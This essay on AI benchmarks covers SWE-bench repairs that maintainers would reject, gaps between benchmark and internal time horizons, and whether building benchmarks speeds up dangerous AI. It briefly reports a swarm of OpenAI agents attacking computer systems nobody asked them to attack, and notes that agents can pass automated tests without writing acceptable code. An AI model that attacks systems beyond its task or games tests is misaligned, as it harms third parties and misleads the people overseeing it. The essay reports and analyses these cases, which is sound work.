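Benchmark scores should be most informative in programming, because a program can check the answers and companies have practised on it for years. But a software project needs more than code that passes tests. METR asked open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review agents' repairs that had passed the automated tests on SWE-bench Verified. In March 2026, it reported that the maintainers would have rejected about half of these repairs.

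At that rate, an agent that scores 60% on the benchmark produces acceptable repairs for only about 30% of the problems. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the agents could not revise their code after a maintainer complained, as human contributors normally can. The agents METR studied were also older than today's.

Scores can still support forecasts if this discount stays constant. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing repairs, an analyst could divide the score by two, and a doubled score would still mean twice as many acceptable repairs. Forecasts become less reliable if the discount changes. Developers who train hard on automated tests may get agents that pass more of them without writing code that anyone would want to maintain, so the score would rise faster than the agents' usefulness. Agents may instead learn to write cleaner code while the score hardly moves.

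Acceptable code still has to become a product. In a 2026 study that MIT Sloan described in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Both numbers are accurate, but anyone who used coding activity to measure economic output would have greatly overestimated the effect. Software teams also have to decide what to build, review it, test it and persuade people to use it. When programming gets faster, work piles up at the slowest of these steps. The extra code could take time to reach finished products, and one release may contain more than it used to, so the 30% may not be the final figure. The flat downloads are harder to explain in these ways, and people have only so much use for new software.

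Ho expects something similar in his own job. If AI got better than Epoch's staff at preparing questions for their podcast, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the recording. He warns that people who reduce a job to one task, and then predict when AI will do the task, will usually predict the end of the job too early.

OpenAI's September report has a more encouraging example. Teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical help channels also fell. Nobody was trying to optimise these numbers, so they are better evidence that AI is really helping than the amount of code is, though they cover only one kind of work at one company. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research will probably grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

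### Twelve minutes or six hours

Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmarks imply time horizons 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. By his calculation, the time horizons projected in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, are more than 110 times too high.

The benchmark side of this comparison is itself an estimate. Naam starts from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and converts them into the horizons METR's method would be expected to give. For the leading edge of the field on 1 September, the result is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. We can work backwards from there:

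26.7 hours ÷ 133 ≈ 12 minutes

26.7 hours ÷ 177 ≈ 9 minutes

On Naam's figures, agents inside OpenAI reach an 80% success rate only on work that takes a person about 12 minutes. If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same internal estimates, the benchmarks imply a little over six hours for the companies' own models. Those smaller ratios are fairer because they compare each company's results at work with its own model's benchmark results, instead of with those of the best model anywhere.

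Naam's data for Google come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The data for OpenAI come from the second of its two 2026 reports titled *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) reports some of the OpenAI results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running finished models).

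METR and OpenAI both express the difficulty of a task in human working time, but they arrive at their figures very differently. OpenAI explained its method in September, and the comparison looks like this if it used the same method in November:

| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A chosen set with clear instructions | Whatever researchers asked agents to do |
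| Human time | Timed attempts by people new to the project, or METR's estimates | Estimates only |
| Judging success | Mostly programs, with checks for cheating | An AI classifier, leaving out uncertain outcomes |
| Human help | None | Researchers could step in |

The last row may overstate what OpenAI's agents can do unaided. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If Naam's internal horizons count those tasks as successes, the horizons for unaided work are shorter than 12 minutes.

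The human times may have the opposite effect. In a small sample from METR's original paper on time horizons, people new to a project took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to resolve the same issues. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a 12-minute task there might take one of METR's newcomers between one and three and a half hours. This could explain most of the 33-fold gap. Automating such a task would still save OpenAI only 12 minutes of a researcher's time, so the shorter figure may be the right one for predicting how much AI speeds up OpenAI.

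One of three criticisms Naam addresses in an addendum is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. Converting index points to hours is fragile beyond 16 hours, the limit of what METR's older tasks could reliably measure. Nguyen and Fithian advise reading any horizon alongside plots of how well human time tracks difficulty for AI, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. Even if human times were off by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler considered, a gap of about 14 would remain.

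A rough check that doesn't use the index also shows a large gap. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies that OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is near two hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a work week, or 20 times as long. The true ratio for Astra may be smaller, because OpenAI's staff probably used other models as well.

Other critics suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. Such a lead would not explain why OpenAI's models do worse on OpenAI's own work than benchmarks imply. But it could weaken Naam's larger conclusion, that fears of imminent superintelligence rest on misleading charts, because figures from two companies cannot rule out faster progress at a third. Naam also criticises Anthropic for redacting most of the key evidence from METR's assessment.

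The reply about impossible tasks is stronger than it sounds. People at work ask for things that can't be done, or that nobody could do from the instructions they gave. Take the invented model from the discussion of task length, with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, and suppose nobody could fulfil 10% of the requests it gets. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it has to succeed at 89% of the possible ones:

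0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89

Its 80% horizon then falls to about 22 minutes, but its 50% horizon only to about three hours. If 20% of the requests were impossible, even a highly capable agent would have no 80% horizon. Leaving out uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI does, may remove some impossible requests from the data, but not those where the agent clearly failed. Naam's choice of 80% therefore makes the gap look larger than it would at 50%. But employers can't avoid impossible requests either, and an agent that recognised and reported them would be more useful than one that spent a day trying to complete them.

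Together, these corrections could reduce the ratio of 33 to a single digit or leave it almost unchanged. For forecasting, whether the ratio is growing matters more than its exact size. A constant ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, they will reach any given length about 18 months after METR's horizons do. That delay is long for a company planning next year's budget, but it gives a government little time to prepare for automated AI research. Computer use offers a precedent for a constant ratio, since its horizons were far shorter than those in programming but, as Ho noted in February, were growing at about the same rate.

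Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations. If so, the delay could be many years, and METR's trend would be a poor guide even to the direction of change over the next few. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI's September report found that researchers were handing over longer, higher-level tasks than before. A researcher who trusts an agent more will give it vaguer instructions, so a four-hour task in October may be harder than one in June, and the agent's success rate could stay flat while the agent improved. OpenAI could test this by giving its newest agents the requests researchers made in June.

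## Acceleration: whether building a benchmark hastens the danger it measures

A benchmark can forecast well and still do harm if it speeds up development of the ability it measures. Before the launch of Open Philanthropy's 2023 programme, Cotra told other safety researchers in an email that she expected the work to shorten the time until superhuman AI. She still wanted to go ahead because she thought better measurements would convince people that powerful AI was close (if it was) and would let companies and governments tie precautions to what models can do.

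Any speeding up of AI capability that results from a benchmark's existence is an acceleration effect. The argument that this effect makes benchmarks a mistake rests on four claims:

1. Benchmarks help developers improve their models or raise money.
2. Developers lack equally good tests of their own.
3. Faster progress in AI is harmful.
4. The harm is greater than the value of an earlier warning.

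The argument fails if any one of these is false, and people who work on AI safety disagree about all of them.

### Help for engineers and investors

A benchmark could hasten the danger it measures, because engineers can test their changes on it and may be able to train models on its tasks. Defenders of benchmarks reply that a test usually covers only a small part of a field. A developer who trained an agent on METR's fine-tuning script would mostly get one that is good at speeding up that script. This defence gets weaker as safety researchers make their tests broader and more realistic, which they keep trying to do.

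The debate about investors centres on METR's chart of time horizons. *Measuring is not enough anymore* quotes Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks, and cited METR's measurements. The essay argues that the chart has probably brought more venture capital into AI, because venture capitalists tend to copy one another. This is plausible, but nobody has pointed to an investment that depended on the chart.

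One reader of the essay objected that METR published the chart in March 2025, too late to influence the models it originally described. The faster trend METR found later also begins with models from 2024, so something other than the chart must have started it.

A chart could still help sustain a trend that it did not start. The essay compares METR's chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who co-founded a chip company, said in 2000 that his law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company invested enough to keep up with the curve. The essay suggests that AI companies likewise try to score well on METR's chart, but gives no evidence for this. Investors also have more information now than they did in 2025. Anthropic is a public company with sales figures, so investors probably learn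 less from another rising line than they did from the first.

### What developers already have

Large AI companies have their own tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see, including the company's internal tests of AI research. Companies also buy training environments by the hundred. If their engineers already have something as good as a new public benchmark, publishing the benchmark informs the public without helping the engineers much.

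Open Philanthropy funded new benchmarks in its 2023 programme because it thought existing tests of agents were poor. If it was right, developers probably lacked good tests too, which somewhat weakens this defence. The defence is stronger in 2026, after years of spending on environments, than it was in 2023.

Companies with plenty of internal tests still competed on SWE-bench Verified. An internal test can show engineers that a new model beats the last one, but not that it beats a competitor's. *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Guthmann, February 2026) started a forum discussion of whether benchmarks have positive expected value (EV), meaning that they do more good than harm on average. Nick Laing replied that they probably do harm, partly because they give companies clear targets and a top rank to compete for.

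A public benchmark probably helps small developers most, since they can't afford to build or buy their own. It may therefore do more to help them catch up than to advance the most capable models. This still carries a risk, because a leading company with rivals close behind will find it harder to slow down.

### Whether slower is safer

Paul Christiano, who then ran METR's parent organisation, doubted that faster progress on agents was harmful. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that sharing tasks, results and even small improvements in agent design makes powerful AI less risky, although it may attract investment. He considered agents a relatively safe way to build powerful AI because they work in steps that people can read. He also worried about an overhang, meaning ability that models already have but nobody has learned to use. If developers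 neglected agents for years and then caught up within months, everyone else would have little time to adjust.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this kind of reasoning. It argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals should regard speeding up public progress as obviously bad. It says that an exception requires far stronger evidence than the danger of an overhang or the likelihood that somebody else will soon do the same work.

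Recent events support the critics. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Agents could still be safer than the alternatives, as Christiano claimed, but the incident makes it harder to treat progress on agents as harmless.

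Amodei also thinks extra time is more valuable now than it was in 2023. He argues that models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His view of 2023 suits his company, which was building models at the time. If he is right, losing half a month did little harm in 2023 but would do much more today.

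### The survey of 2023

Whether the harm exceeds the value of a warning is a matter of judgement, and Cotra did not want to rely only on her own because she was worried about the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several well-meaning people who can each take a step that affects all the others. If each relies on her own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because one person who is too optimistic is enough.

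The effect can be large. Suppose ten funders consider a harmful project, and each has an independent 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one pays for it is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

As a safeguard, Cotra asked whether most informed people would want her to stop. She sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and 30 replied. The main question was whether the programme would be good or bad overall, leaving aside whether Open Philanthropy had better uses for its time and money.

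| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Twenty-five of the 30 (83%) were at least leaning in favour. The group's first instincts were less enthusiastic, with 16 liking the idea immediately and 11 feeling torn.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have been in favour. Cotra's choice of the 47 is a bigger problem. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is very pessimistic about AI, but she was choosing who would judge her own proposal. In her email, she told them that she thought the benefits outweighed the harm, and she linked to her summary of the arguments. Of the 17 respondents who agreed to be named, at least two, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser,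 worked at Open Philanthropy, and another, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder of Anthropic.

The respondents may also have made the same mistakes as one another. Most rated their views as independent, but they belonged to a small field in which people read each other's work. One respondent, Christiano, had published his defence of sharing information that summer and is married to Cotra. She disclosed the marriage and said that because of it METR, then called ARC Evals, could not apply for the money.

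The answers don't show how much good or harm people expected. "Positive" meant that respondents were as confident as they ever got about disputed questions of AI strategy, a level that for some might be barely more than 50%. If 25 people expect a small benefit and one expects a disaster, the group might do better to listen to the person who expects the disaster.

Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher, was one of the more confident supporters of building benchmarks. He was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, because they focus more on safety and do less to advance AI in general. His reasoning supports testing AI's ability to steal or sabotage before testing its ability to do office work. It is less useful for deciding whether to test AI research, where the dangerous ability is also the one companies most want.

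Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned towards yes but said a lot depended on how much work on advanced agents the programme would pay for or encourage. He would have disliked a $5 million training run that taught a leading model to act in many game environments. He thought smaller runs, costing less than about $1 million and further training existing models, were probably worthwhile.

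Nate Soares, who led MIRI, answered that he had no idea. He agreed that people needed to see what AI could do, but thought there was a good chance that tests would miss the real problems and create a false sense of security. He thought even accurate tests might not help, because he knew of no workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities arrived. He wanted people to work instead on hard limits on what developers could build.

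### Grants to people who build agents

Habryka's condition became the subject of a public dispute in 2024, when a critic pointed out that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were also developing agents. One went to Carnegie Mellon for the work of Graham Neubig, who had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main product was OpenDevin, an open-source agent for writing software. The other, for $1,045,620, went to Princeton for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, a co-author of SWE-bench.

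Open Philanthropy had anticipated the problem. Its launch slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, rule out projects to build more capable agents. At the launch, Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy acknowledged that a benchmark team would have to put some work into building a capable agent to show what existing models could do, but he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

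Measuring what agents can do is hard to separate from improving them. A team that tests models with a bad harness will underestimate them, so it has a good reason to build a better one, which anyone can use if the code is public. When Neubig and his colleagues built TheAgentCompany, they tested most models in OpenHands, formerly called OpenDevin. Open Philanthropy described its grant as money for a benchmark. One commenter suggested that the grant paid for OpenDevin, but the team's use of OpenHands doesn't show that.

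Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the principle. He argued that a funder can reasonably pay people for useful work even if they also do harmful work, especially when it is easy to tell whether they did what they promised, as it usually is with a benchmark. The money might even draw their attention away from the harmful work. He expected a new benchmark mostly to replace some other target developers would have used anyway, though he thought the danger would grow as AI came closer to having major effects. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants because projects like these are often underwhelming.

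The two grants totaled about $1.6 million, a tiny amount next to the billions OpenAI spends on computing power for research. But a benchmark's influence has little to do with its cost; the influential SWE-bench, for example, came from a university group.

### Whether anyone in power acts on the results

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. Open Philanthropy had some reason to expect that someone would, since 16 AI companies had signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

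By early 2025 some people in AI safety had lost patience with this plan. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued that no scientific result would replace advocacy, and that findings have to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock answered that tests also help experts understand the situation. Others defended benchmarks as a way to set thresholds in laws that politicians will pass only if AI turns out to be a big deal. One participant proposed asking political staff which result would change their minds, but another doubted that the staff could predict this.

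Michael Dickens made a similar complaint in the discussion Guthmann started. When a benchmark reveals a new danger, he wrote, safety researchers raise concerns and the people with power ignore them. As an example, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI had released models that might have crossed the companies' own thresholds for dangerous weapons knowledge. Laing expected that only an obvious jump in ability, or an accident that affected the general public, would cause alarm.

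Both sides of this debate could cite events from the autumn of 2026. METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and about three weeks later the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to the company about it. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It wanted to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and it is moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

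No benchmark clearly caused the decision to delay. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, two months before METR published its assessment. His first reason was that AI was speeding up AI research, which companies know partly from measurements. His second was the attack by OpenAI's agents, which fits Laing's prediction better. Nolan reports that the decision was not a response to any particular incident. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% after the announcement, so caution may cost a company less than people fear, though share prices move for many reasons.

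One company's delay also does little to postpone a danger that its competitors could create. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that all leading developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous ability, and resume once they have analysed it and taken adequate precautions. One test result could then delay the whole field. Amodei also wants companies to coordinate, but says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

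Amodei (2026) has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require risk assessments, testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. If enacted, these laws would give test results the enforcement that Elmore found missing.

### A break-even calculation

The dispute is easier to follow with numbers, even invented ones. Suppose that a benchmark brings dangerous AI forward by half a month. Suppose too that there is a 2% chance that its results prompt a delay of 12 months across the whole field. The expected effect is:

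0.02 × 12 − 0.5 = −0.26 months

On average, then, the benchmark costs the world about a week. With a 5% chance of the same delay, it gains a few days:

0.05 × 12 − 0.5 = +0.1 months

The two sides balance at a probability of 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 4.2%. Few people would be confident they could tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance, so sensible people could easily disagree about whether to build the benchmark.

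Other changes to the assumptions matter just as much:

| Assumptions (the benchmark always costs half a month) | Expected gain | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a 12-month delay | 0.24 months | −0.26 |
| 5% chance of a 12-month delay | 0.60 months | +0.10 |
| 5% chance of a six-week delay | 0.07 months | −0.43 |
| 2% chance of a 12-month delay, with each month of delay worth two lost months | 0.48 months | −0.02 |
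| 5% chance of a 12-month delay, and a 1% chance that a misleadingly low score prevents one | 0.48 months | −0.02 |

If the best outcome is a delay like Anthropic's six weeks, the benchmark needs about a 36% chance of achieving it to break even, assuming every other developer waits too. The fourth row applies Amodei's view that time has become more valuable, assuming the benchmark uses up time early and the delay comes late. The last row covers Soares's worry about false security, where a 1% chance is enough to cancel the gain.

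Nobody has measured any of these inputs. The acceleration effect is especially hard to estimate, because researchers can't observe how the same years would have gone without the benchmark. They could compare progress in fields that have popular benchmarks with progress in fields that don't. Epoch AI found a speed-up in programming and maths, where good tests are plentiful. This is consistent with benchmarks accelerating progress, but those fields might have advanced quickly anyway.

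The chance of a delay is no easier to estimate. An estimate would require a record of many worrying results and what people did after each one, and so far there are only a handful of cases, with disputed causes. The relative value of early and late months depends on what safety researchers would do with them. Nobody can count the precautions that people didn't take because a low score gave them false security.

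The calculation also leaves out benefits that don't require a delay. A company that sees a dangerous ability coming can improve its security while it keeps building. Guthmann lists two more: knowing which defences to develop, and having the tools that countries would need to check compliance with a treaty. The only harm the calculation counts is lost time, so it leaves out any harm from a closer race, in which companies might take less care.

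Existing tests reduce both the acceleration a new benchmark causes and the value of its warning, though by different amounts. If developers already have good internal tests, the half month of acceleration might shrink to a tenth of a month, and a 0.8% chance of a 12-month delay would be enough to offset it. The public can't see those internal tests, so it would still need the benchmark for its warning. If another public benchmark already measured the same ability, it would have given most of that warning too.

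### What to publish

Building a benchmark doesn't oblige anyone to publish all of it. The launch slides for the 2023 programme already suggested that researchers could reduce some risks by not releasing their benchmarks. The main choices have different effects on developers and the public:

| | Publish tasks and scores | Publish only scores | Share results privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers practise on the tasks? | Yes | No, unless they get copies | No, unless they get copies |
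| Can high scores attract investors? | Yes | Yes | Only if they leak |
| Can outsiders check the test? | Yes | Only through examples or audits | No |
| Who gets the warning? | Everyone | Everyone | Chosen officials or companies |

Keeping the tasks private makes the most difference when developers could train on them directly. If privacy halved the acceleration in the invented example without changing the chance of a delay, the break-even point would fall from 4.2% to 2.1%. But privacy may also lower the chance of a delay, because governments have less reason to act on a number that nobody can check. It doesn't reduce the effect on investors, since Grady and Huang needed only a trend on a chart, not the tasks themselves.

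Private sharing avoids that effect. It could work well for a test of how much a model helps with cyberattacks, for example, where a few officials can act quickly and publicity might help attackers. It works badly if those officials prefer to do nothing, because nobody else knows enough to complain. For a test of how well a model does AI research, the best compromise seems to be to publish the scores and a few example tasks and let independent experts inspect the rest, because companies would find the tasks useful and the public has a strong interest in the result.

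Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of the company, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic's reason is a version of the acceleration argument against benchmarks. The argument is stronger here than usual, because a competitor would probably learn more from details of how a leading laboratory speeds up its research than from a test score. But those details are also commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy is for safety.

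Redactions don't always matter this much. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had removed, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions or the tone. In the Anthropic report, the missing evidence was central, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers would need to see it to form their own view. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that METR found no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, and regrets that Anthropic's redactions extend to this point. This may be the finding that matters most for what happens next, and the public has to take it largely on trust.

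METR limited the damage by keeping the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

On 27 November, the parliamentary committee asked for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

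Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with each other ahead of public safety.

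Byrne's proposal would cause little acceleration if nothing leaked. The committee would still need technical help to judge the evidence, and the public would have to trust the committee as well as METR. A company that volunteers such information also takes on a burden that its competitors don't. The law could remove that disadvantage by requiring every leading developer to disclose the same figures to the same officials, who could then publish industry totals without revealing how any one laboratory works.
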